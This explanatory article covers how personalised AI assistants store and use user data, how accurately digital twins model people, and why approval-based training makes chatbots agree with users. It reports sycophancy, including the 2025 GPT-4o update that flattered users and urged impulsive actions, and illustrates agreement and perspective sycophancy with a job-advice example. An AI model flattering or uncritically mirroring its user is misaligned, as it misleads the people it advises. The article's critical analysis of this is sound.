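# Personalised AI Systems That Reflect Their Users, and the Risks of Self-Reinforcing or Manipulative Mirroring

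## What personalised AI is and how it takes in a user's data

Personalised AI is software that uses information about a person to adapt its answers to them. Today it is nearly always a chatbot built on a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, with access to the user's past conversations, stored facts about them, a short description of who they are, and sometimes their email. People use these chatbots to plan holidays and write reports, and also to ask for advice about a marriage or a career. Because the answers draw on what the user has already said, they can reflect the user's own opinions, habits and self-image.

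A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Each prediction depends on the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and on its context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes that other software has fetched. The model itself keeps nothing between conversations. If a chatbot greets a user on Tuesday by the name they gave on Monday, other software saved the name and put it back into the context.

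A generic chatbot answers without any stored information about the user. It samples its answer y from p(y|x), the probability of each possible answer given the question x. A personalised chatbot samples from p(y|x,u), where u is the user's data. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial of personalised advice, defines personalisation similarly, as a system adapting its behaviour using information it has or can infer about an individual, so that its output shifts from generic to tailored.

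In the idealised case a simple identity connects the two distributions:

p(y|x) = Σ p(u|x) · p(y|x,u), summing over all possible users u.

So the generic answer is an average over everyone who might have sent that question, weighted by how likely each person was to send it. Real models only approximate this, but it explains why generic advice is so hedged, since the same words have to suit a reader with debts and a reader with savings. It also shows that generic and personalised answers are less distinct than their names suggest, because the question x itself contains clues about who sent it. For example, a generic chatbot can infer a good deal about someone who writes four angry paragraphs about their boss.

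An AI mirrors a user when its answers reflect the user's own style, opinions, values or self-image. Personalisation can happen without mirroring, as when a recipe leaves out nuts because the user has an allergy. Mirroring is not always a fault, since a ghostwriter's job requires it. It becomes a problem when it is excessive, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy comes in two kinds. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation of what users say, do or think of themselves. Perspective sycophancy is excessive framing of information from the user's own viewpoint, and it can occur without explicit agreement. A reasonable standard for judging excess in both cases is what a well-informed adviser with no wish to please would have written. A generic chatbot can show either kind because users state their views in their questions, and stored data gives it more to agree with.

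### One question, with and without a profile

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job, and its context contains nothing else. The chatbot answers that the decision depends on her savings, whether the problem is the work or the employer, and how easily she could find another job. It suggests that she list what would have to change for her to stay, and asks what is wrong.

Now suppose the software adds a user profile, a short stored summary of a person's traits, preferences, circumstances and opinions. It records that she works in hospital administration, has six months of savings, sees herself as someone who stays too long out of loyalty, and says her manager takes credit for her work. According to the new answer, six months of savings would cover a typical job search, she has a pattern of staying too long out of loyalty and this looks like another instance, and a manager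 who takes credit for other people's work rarely changes.

The remark about savings is what personalisation is for. The remark about loyalty is mirroring, because it repeats her description of herself as if it were an outside observer's diagnosis. The profile recorded that she *says* her manager takes credit, but the AI treats this as fact, which is perspective sycophancy. The AI did not tell her to resign, but if it had said that she was right to go and brave to consider it, that would have been agreement sycophancy as well. The AI could have given a better answer from the same profile by using the savings figure and then asking how the manager would describe the last project.

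OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, shows answers to the same question with and without stored information. A user asks what to buy so that the flash on an underwater camera sets its own exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long compatibility checklist. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and lights, and recommends a specific trigger that fits them. The second answer is clearly better, which is presumably why OpenAI chose the example. The user can check whether a trigger fits a housing, but when the question is about a career, much of what a profile contributes is the user's own account of events, which ChatGPT can't verify from anything in the context.

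### How the data gets in

The most direct way for users to give a personalised AI their data is to write what they want the model to take into account, and how they want it to answer, in a box in the settings. ChatGPT's version is called custom instructions. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as a standing request for vegetarian recipes or a reminder that the user doesn't own a car. The software keeps the text as the user wrote it, and the user can read all of it. The text leaves out anything the user didn't think to mention or preferred not to. Custom instructions also don't change until someone edits them, so something a user wrote during a bad month can keep affecting answers long afterwards, even for a year.

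At the other extreme, a developer could place the whole chat history in the context. This is more or less what happens within a single conversation, which is why a long exchange can become personal even with every memory feature switched off. The full record preserves wording, order, doubts and changes of mind, and users can check it against their own transcripts. But every model has a context limit, and years of conversation would exceed it, so products search the history instead. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant passages in old conversations and the model receives only those. The user sees the search happen, along with links to the original chats. A passage that the search misses has no effect on the answer, however important it was.

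Chatbot companies use "memory" to mean a system that saves information from past conversations and puts some of it into the context of later ones. It works in four steps. Suppose a user writes at the end of a terrible week that they feel like quitting.

1. Extract. A model reads the message and writes a note: "User wants to leave their job."
2. Store. The software files the note with the others, perhaps with a date.
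3. Retrieve. Three months later the user asks about mortgages, and the software picks out the note as relevant.
4. Insert. The note goes into the context alongside the question, where the model reads it as a fact about the user.

The answer now comes from p(y|x, r(x, m(u))), where m turns the raw data into notes and r selects some of them for this question. Whatever m or r drops cannot influence the answer. In this example, m dropped the dreadful week and recorded a mood as an intention. Mistakes in m can also make a model agree with its user more. Products differ in what they show, but users can usually see the notes and can seldom see which ones were selected.

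Companies differ over when to write the notes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their approach. ChatGPT's original saved memories, from April 2024, were notes that the system wrote during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as the word "remember". OpenAI found that these notes became outdated. For example, a user who had asked for dinner in Singapore would keep getting Singapore restaurants after flying home. Its newer method, which it calls dreaming, runs in the background, reads across many conversations and keeps rewriting a combined summary, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" once July has passed. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Claude's older memory summarised a user's conversations every 24 hours, while the current one saves individual topics during the conversation. Background synthesis handles change better, but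 it makes it harder for a user to trace a line in the summary to the remark that produced it.

A profile compresses the data further, turning notes about events into a description of a person. In their trial, Akbulut and colleagues built two versions of u for different groups of participants. For one group, the software wrote a running summary of earlier sessions at the end of each day and added it to the next day's instructions to the model. The other group filled in a survey about their lives, hobbies and personality (the median time was 26 minutes), and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the replies into a written persona. A score of four out of five on one item became "often stays on task", and a high score on the scale that psychologists call need for cognition became "likes mental challenges". The persona keeps the gist of the answers but leaves out the margin of error and the fact that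 people were rating themselves. A profile that a model infers from conversation is a step further removed, because the user never answered the question. People can correct such a profile only if the product shows it to them.

Linked accounts bring in material that the user never wrote for a chatbot. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced in January that US users could choose to connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini. The assistant draws on the original records when a request seems to call for them, so little of their content is lost. The main thing missing is the reason behind a record. A receipt for a child's car seat, for example, may be for a present for a friend. Users can see which apps they have connected, but hardly anyone could list what ten years of email contains. A good part of it also concerns other people, who have not opted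 in. Google describes the feature as offering "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world".

### Training on one person's writing

All of these methods change the context but not the model's parameters. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, changes the parameters. If θ stands for the original parameters, a developer who fine-tunes on one person's messages or diaries gets new parameters θ′, and the chatbot samples from the new model's p(y|x) with no notes in the context. Fine-tuning is good at picking up what is hard to put in a note, such as rhythm, favourite words and the subjects a person keeps returning to. However, users can't trace an answer to its source. They have no list to inspect, and deleting a diary entry afterwards doesn't change θ′, so they can judge the result only by talking to it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment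 by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred models fine-tuned on their preference data to generic models, and also to models that had the user's information in the prompt. Such preferences don't establish accuracy, which is still in dispute for digital twins, models built to predict how a particular person would answer.

Fine-tuning a model for one person also differs from ordinary training on customers' chats, which produces a model shared by everyone and not tailored to any one user. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if a setting allows it.

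An early and much-discussed personal chatbot shows how easily people confuse the two methods. In November 2022 the artist and programmer Michelle Huang described on Twitter how she had used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to talk to her "inner child". The chatbot drew on more than ten years of diaries, in which she had written almost every day about homework, crushes, dreams and fears. It was a self-clone, a chatbot built to speak as its own user, in this case at the age of 14. It told her that love mattered more than freedom. When she let it ask the questions, it asked whether she had followed her dreams, and praised her warmly. Huang compared the exchange to texting her past self in real time, and thought the diaries kept her own memory from distorting it.

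Accounts differ on whether Huang trained the model on her diaries or only prompted it with them. The Decoder's *Artist trains an AI chatbot with her diary* describes a fine-tuned model, but the recipe it reprints from Huang is a prompt, with a line introducing Present Michelle and Young Michelle, a slot for diary entries, and a space for the question. This suggests she used prompting. If so, very little of the diary can have reached the model at once, because GPT-3's context held about 3,000 words at most, and somebody had to choose which entries to paste. According to The Decoder, a user could also set the tone by adding that the young self was loving, gentle and very kind, so a kind answer may come more from that line than from anything the child wrote. Huang was surprised by how well the chatbot guessed her present interests, though she said this took a lot of trial and error.

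### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Unlike Huang, most users of a memory feature do not pick their own material. The best evidence on what the software picks for them comes from Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mainly in Europe and the United States, who requested their own data under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The records showed each time ChatGPT had called its internal tool for saving a memory. They contained 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people, in conversations with 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every eleven messages.

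Only 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT initiated the other 96%. The researchers identified requests by searching for trigger words such as "remember", "store" and "save". The words listed in the paper are all English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages, so the true share of requests may be somewhat higher. It would have to be many times higher for requests to account for most entries. Users could read and delete the entries.

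Just over half the entries, 52%, had psychological content, such as desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs. One recorded that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Another described someone who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little access to doctors. But 73% of the psychological entries were classed as desires, which included ordinary preferences and goals as well as deep longings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the entries, and two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with it about 93% of the time. Of all entries, 7% held data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless asked.

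Press coverage has tended to blur the distinction between psychological details that users state and those that a system infers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reproduced a post claiming that ChatGPT was secretly profiling every user, though the article was more careful. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each entry with the user's history. It classified 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana". The ratings cover all entries together, so the number of psychological entries that were guesses is unknown.

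The paper's headline figure for faithfulness is higher, at 84%, but it deserves less weight. It measures the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's record, and an entry like "User likes Nirvana" scores fairly well on that test. The record also included earlier memories, and the overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. Dash and colleagues suggest that old entries may influence the writing of new ones.

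The study covers the older design, in which ChatGPT kept a list of separate entries. For many users, background synthesis has since replaced that design. Nobody has published a comparable audit of the newer system, which has no separate save events for researchers to count.

### What the main assistants offer in late 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now combine several of these routes. OpenAI says ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Claude has chat search on paid plans and memory on all plans. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that the same memory now also works in Cowork, the company's tool for handing Claude whole tasks. Google has gone furthest with linked accounts. On 23 November 2026, Stein (2026), in *A more tailored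 Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, announced that people who opt in can connect Google Wallet to AI Mode in Search, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow within weeks. AI Mode could already connect to Gmail, Calendar and Photos.

Default settings matter more than optional ones because most people never open the settings menus. Claude's memory is on by default for individual customers and off for organisations until an administrator enables it. It leaves out health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user chooses to include them, in which case the user gets a notice each time Claude saves such information. Anthropic excludes some items, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks to include them. OpenAI lists no such exclusions on its help page, where it warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.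 Google's linked accounts are off until the user connects them. After that, Google personalises every new chat unless the user turns personalisation off for that chat, and a button lets the user regenerate an answer without it. This gives ordinary users a rare chance to compare an answer from p(y|x,u) with one from something close to p(y|x).

AI systems differ in how much of their stored information they show users. Claude's settings list every stored topic as a short text that the user can open, edit or delete. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a similar page, added to Gemini in November 2026, which sorts stored information into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and includes a history of changes. The page is officially for adults in the US on a paid plan, although Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad. ChatGPT also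 shows a summary, but OpenAI says this leaves out some information, including details the company considers unsuitable for display. The list of sources that can appear beneath a ChatGPT answer may also be incomplete. Users can therefore correct what is in the summary and still not know everything that shaped a reply. Even a complete list, such as Claude's, does not show how a particular topic changed an answer.

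Deletion can surprise users of all three products, because the same fact is often stored in more than one place. Under Claude's older design, deleting a conversation also deleted the memories that came from it, but now those memories remain. ChatGPT also keeps a saved memory after its chat is deleted, and the option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a subject without erasing it. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a linked account to both delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app. Each company offers a temporary or incognito mode for conversations that users don't want added to memory, though ChatGPT's can still draw on existing memories unless the user selects the unpersonalised version at the start.

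Some assistants now also let users transfer their profiles. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives users a prompt to paste into another assistant to bring its memory of them to Gemini, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Anthropic has an experimental feature for both importing and exporting memory. A person who changes assistants can therefore carry over the old assistant's description of them, including any mistakes they never noticed.

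## How accurately a personalised model represents its user

A stored profile can be wrong about a user for years without anyone noticing, because ordinary use of an assistant seldom tests it. Researchers can test more directly how much a model can work out about someone from text by using digital twins, which are models set up to answer as a particular person would. They put new questions to both the twin and the person and compare the answers. A twin's score is only indirect evidence about assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which use a profile to advise people rather than impersonate them, but twins and assistants both depend on this ability.

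### Twins of 1,784 people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test so far in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used a panel of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. To make each digital twin, they put all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the context of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 new studies, registered in advance, with 1,784 of these people, and each twin answered the same questions as the person it represented. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

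The researchers scored the twins in two ways. Accuracy is one minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, while 0 means the twins' answers don't help predict which people gave higher answers.

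| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the generic model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record of 500+ answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points higher than the 63% that random answers score. Using the full record raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over the generic model, and its advantage over using 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant.

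Personalisation had a larger effect on the correlation, which more than doubled but remained low at 0.197. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between people's answers that the twins account for, which is about 4%. If the answers follow a bell curve, using the twins to guess which of two randomly chosen people gave the higher answer would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

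The full record improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, so each is off by one. Twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5, which are still off by one but in the right order. That order is useful to a company that wants to know who is more likely to buy something, but much less useful to someone who wants to know how they themselves feel.

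People are hard to predict from questionnaires by any method, which is part of the problem. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, which were answers the twins weren't given. Even with 650 people's data, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29.

### Five distortions

After seeing these results, Peng and colleagues described five patterns in the errors. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 from the generic model's answer and 0.252 from the answer of the person it represented. Personalisation, the step from p(y|x) to p(y|x,u), moved the answers in roughly the right direction,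 but not far enough.

The twins also stereotyped. Their answers were even closer (0.132) to those of twins built from demographics alone, which suggests that most of the 500 answers made little difference. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the study's 2026 publication in *Science Advances*, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman rather than as the individual woman it represents.

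Representation bias meant that twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits.

The fourth distortion is ideological. Twins were more likely than their humans to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and their answers were more accepting of employers who use algorithms to hire. The twins also under-reported how much their humans used Netflix and TikTok. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab involved in the work, describes a related "blue-shift", in which richer descriptions of a persona led to more progressive answers, although one would expect more detail about a person to reduce any general lean.

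Finally, the twins were hyper-rational. They failed to reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose an option more often when it sits between two extremes. They also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, while the humans made mistakes. An assistant with the same fault would overestimate how much its user already understands.

### Why another study reported 85% accuracy

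*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model could simulate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life story, family, work, money and politics. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's context and had the model answer 177 questions as that person would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers reported that the model reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later.

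That figure is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Suppose Maria answers 100 survey questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers, its relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%, although it was wrong 32 times. If Tom repeats only 60 of his answers and his twin matches 51, the result is also 85%, with 49 errors. Dividing by consistency is fair, because no twin should have to predict Maria's answers better than she does herself. But readers can easily mistake the result for the share of answers the twin got right. In the study itself, the simulations matched 69% of answers and the participants repeated 81%.

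The ratio also has a high baseline. In a November 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues found that giving everyone the most common answer to each question would match 59.3% of answers, while the participants' own consistency was 79.5%. A "twin" with no information about any individual would therefore have a relative accuracy of about 75%.

The two teams also computed correlation differently. For personality, Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with the twin's five. A model can do well on this measure by reproducing patterns common to most people, such as rating themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, and a simulation given only demographics reached 0.73. Peng and colleagues computed the correlation across people for each outcome. The appendix to the 2026 revision gives both versions for the interview simulations. For personality, the correlation is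 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people. For games in which people decided how to share or invest real money, the figures are 0.48 and 0.11.

The remaining gap probably comes from differences in the questions. According to the revision, the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten survey items and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Many of the mega-study's questions covered subjects that the panel's earlier answers had barely touched. The two results are compatible because a model can often predict what someone would say on a subject close to what they have already told it, but does much worse on unfamiliar subjects. Users of a personalised assistant can't easily tell which kind of prediction they are getting.

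Three members of Park's team co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. The team designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterwards. It has published its code and aggregate results, and the revision reports the unfavourable figures as well as the favourable ones.

### Newer models and fine-tuning

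The revision replaced GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With the interview alone, the share of matching answers rose from 65.6% to 69.4%. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised it to 72.8%, or 92% of the participants' own consistency. Park and colleagues also checked for the mega-study's distortions. A simulation built from demographics matched the generic model 75% of the time and the person it represented only 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues had found. A simulation built from the interview and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. It also showed almost no political lean. On eight measures of distortion, the richer data closed about half the gap between the demographic simulations and real people, but it removed none of the distortions completely and did not reduce hyper-rationality.

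Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on the participants' own responses, which raised its score on the survey from 69.0% to 75.2%. But this training used many people's answers to the same kinds of question, which one person's private diary can't supply. In the money games, the fine-tuned model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on their panel, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from plain GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero. A late-2026 model might do better, though *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which calls every twin a "lossy representation" of a person, gives one reason to doubt it. It cites work on the Psych-201 benchmark in which training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant made its behaviour less like people's. On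 the same benchmark, giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals.

The content of the input seems to matter more than its amount. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that twins' performance depended mainly on the psychological relevance of the input. Park and colleagues' experiments with shortened interviews are consistent with this. Deleting 80% of the transcript lowered performance on the survey by only about two points, and reducing it to bullet points lowered performance by less than one. However, a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better than a list of demographic facts (59.7% against 60.4%).

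This suggests that custom instructions, which are more or less such a paragraph, are a poor way to represent a user. It is more encouraging for memory systems, because it suggests that summarising loses little if the underlying material is good. Ordinary chats may not be good material, though. In the audit of ChatGPT's memory by Dash and colleagues, the 65 people with entries had about 32 short notes each, and none of those notes came from a two-hour interview about their childhood, health and debts.

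### Whether "digital twin" is the right name

*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that these systems should not be called digital twins. Engineers use the term for a computer model of a physical object, such as an aircraft, that is continuously updated with sensor data. A car dashboard that updates from the car's sensors would qualify, but even a precise 3D model would not if it were static. Companies have borrowed the term for chatbots that imitate patients, customers or dead relatives. The paper considers three possible meanings of "digital twin" when applied to a person, and argues that current systems fit none of them.

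On the behaviourist reading, a twin only has to produce what the person would plausibly have said, well enough that people who know them can't tell the difference. Annoni and colleagues cite an experiment, published in 2024, on a model fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Researchers asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, collecting four answers from the model to each. Experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog could largely pick out his real answers, though the experiment's age makes it weak evidence about today's models. Annoni and colleagues also argue that a twin can be inaccurate because a model falls back on what is typical where personal data is missing, and sometimes makes things up even when it has the data. They add that a trained model doesn't change as the person does. That is true of fine-tuned parameters, but less so of a memory that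 software keeps rewriting.

The representational reading is more demanding because the system must have the information that makes up a person's identity and act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. Annoni and colleagues imagine a model trained only on the writings of another philosopher, Derek Parfit. It might produce new arguments in his style while containing nothing about his friendships or his passion for photography. They also require the model to reach correct conclusions about a person for the right reasons. A model might infer that Parfit liked photography from the fact that many men of his background did, when the real cause might have been years of trips to Venice. This objection fits the evidence on stereotyping well, and a higher score on a survey wouldn't answer it.

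On the phenomenal reading, a twin would need to have experiences like the person's own. Annoni and colleagues think current models are almost certainly not conscious. Few researchers who build twins claim otherwise, but some companies come close in their marketing. Eternos, for example, offers to preserve a person's "essence".

The best defence of personalised models is that a copy can be useful without being complete. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) treats likeness as a matter of degree that depends on who is judging and for how long. If a judge can tell the person from the clone with accuracy a, the clone's indiscernibility is 1 − |2a − 1|. The same clone scores 0.9 with a stranger who is right 55% of the time and 0.1 with a spouse who is right 95% of the time. Brunet proposes the "delegate", a partial clone limited to one task and a fixed lifespan, which needs to be convincing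 only within that task. A similar defence could be made of the model Earp and colleagues proposed to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. It is fair to compare its predictions with the guesses relatives would otherwise make, which can also be wrong.

Brunet also thinks that a clone should match the range of answers a person might give and how likely each one is, rather than repeat their exact answers, since people don't always answer the same way twice. By that standard, current simulations are too consistent. When Park and colleagues ran their interview-based simulations twice, the survey answers matched 96% of the time, while the people being simulated gave the same answers 80% of the time after two weeks. In the money games, the figures were 89% and 53%.

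This reply justifies many of the tools, but it hardly justifies calling them "twins", since a delegate is by design only part of a person. Annoni and colleagues worry about the name's effect at a bedside, where relatives would defer to a system that sounds like the patient even when they know something it doesn't. Voinea and colleagues think "twin" claims too little, because a twin is a different person and these models are meant to simulate the very person they are modelled on. They prefer "AI SIM", for simulated mind. Annoni and colleagues have the better case, given a correlation of 0.20 on unfamiliar questions.

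### Why a poor portrait can feel accurate

Users mostly judge a personalised model's description of them by whether it feels right. This is a poor test because people tend to accept vague, mostly favourable descriptions as specifically true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In the classic demonstration, in 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, which each believed was individual to them. On average, they rated its accuracy above four out of five.

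A model's statement about its user is evidence of insight only if it fits that user better than it fits other people. "You are harder on yourself than people realise" might seem true to nine users in ten, so a user's agreement is almost no evidence that the model knows them. "You apologise to your sister when you are angry with your mother" would fit very few people, so getting it right would be some evidence that the model knows the user. Flattery makes agreement even less reliable, because people are less inclined to check a compliment.

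A 2023 study of life narratives shows how hard such ratings are to interpret. *Can ChatGPT help us form personal narratives?* (Moser, 2023) describes how Abigail Blyler and Martin Seligman of the University of Pennsylvania asked 26 people to record 50 unedited thoughts over 48 hours, some as simple as "I'm hungry". From these thoughts and a few demographic details, ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote each person a story of who they were. Twenty-five participants rated their story mostly or completely accurate, and 19 reported learning something new about themselves. Blyler called the narratives "highly accurate".

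In Moser's account, nobody rated a narrative written for someone else, so the ratings can't separate what ChatGPT had worked out about a person from what almost anyone would have accepted. An experiment could test this by giving each participant two unlabelled narratives, their own and a stranger's. If people scored their own at 4.5 out of 5 and the stranger's at 4.2, personalisation would account for only 0.3 points. Peng and colleagues' comparison with a generic model follows the same logic, and most of the apparent accuracy there did not depend on personalisation.

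Some of the narratives may well have been specific and true. But a chatbot can also be specific by repeating details the user supplied. In the earlier example, the profile that described a woman as too loyal feels accurate to her because she wrote that herself. The 19 people who learned something new had read more than a repetition of their own words, but a new idea about oneself can be plausible and still be wrong.

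### Old data and missing data

Even a perfect record of a user goes out of date. Park and colleagues' participants changed about one survey answer in five within two weeks, so an exact copy of their first answers would have been wrong about a fifth of the time by then. Some of those changes are noise, caused by things like a misread question or a bad mood. But on 108 of the 131 questions the researchers could compare, participants were more consistent over two weeks than General Social Survey respondents are over the two years between waves, which is what one would expect if views also drift. A model may give a 2024 note about someone's religion or marriage as much weight as one from last week. Michelle Huang's chatbot used old data on purpose, because she wanted to talk to her 14-year-old self, but a user who asks for career advice generally wants it to fit who they are now.

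Even an up-to-date record contains only what somebody wrote down. Annoni and colleagues point out that transcripts leave out tone of voice, gestures and pauses, that unspoken thoughts never enter the data, and that people edit how they present themselves when they know a system is recording them. People also tell chatbots more about some parts of their lives than others. Someone who asks for help after every argument with their partner but never mentions the pleasant evenings will seem, from their chat history, to be in a miserable relationship.

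The money games are the best evidence on how much this matters. Two hours of interview improved predictions of what people said about their attitudes and personality, but not of how much they gave away or invested. For those amounts, no prompted simulation was more accurate than guessing the average for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves and the values they express, but not how they behave when something is at stake. The mega-study is consistent with this, since the twins' correlations were lower on questions where one answer would make a person look good.

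Records of behaviour might fill part of this gap. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model accurately predicted someone's later behaviour from a log of their everyday computer use, collected with consent. Assistants with access to a user's email, calendar and purchases are starting to collect similar records. They may come to predict what users do more accurately than they could from users' descriptions of themselves.

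## Why a model that knows its user agrees with them more

An assistant that can predict what its user would say can often predict what the user would like to hear. Whether it says those things depends on its training, and companies train chatbots largely on human approval.

Developers usually train chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Then they train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The reward model will score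 it only about 0.2 higher. But developers train the chatbot to get high scores, not to match the 55% rate, so it may give the agreeable answer far more often than that.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI provided the best-known example by accident. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

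One of the changes was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer. But OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reports that some expert testers were uneasy about the model's style. It also reports that OpenAI had no test for excessive friendliness and went ahead because users in trials liked the update. Those trials had the same weakness as the training, since they also measured whether people liked an answer at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

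It is unclear how much personalisation contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this change, the new feedback signal and fresher data may have acted together. The Decoder states that memory made the effect stronger, a firmer claim than OpenAI made. The episode is good evidence about the effects of training on user approval, but only weak evidence about the effects of stored user data. OpenAI still drew a lesson that points towards more personalisation, writing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

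### How much people reward agreement

People choose the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, but the gap varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured it at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three large collections of human choices between answers. A grader model judged whether the user's claim was sound and then scored how far each answer agreed with it. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to study differences in values.

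Some of this preference for agreeable answers is healthy, because it was often strongest where the user was right. It is more worrying where the user made an unsound moral claim. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So a company's choice of raters, and the task it gives them, affects how much unwarranted agreement its chatbot learns.

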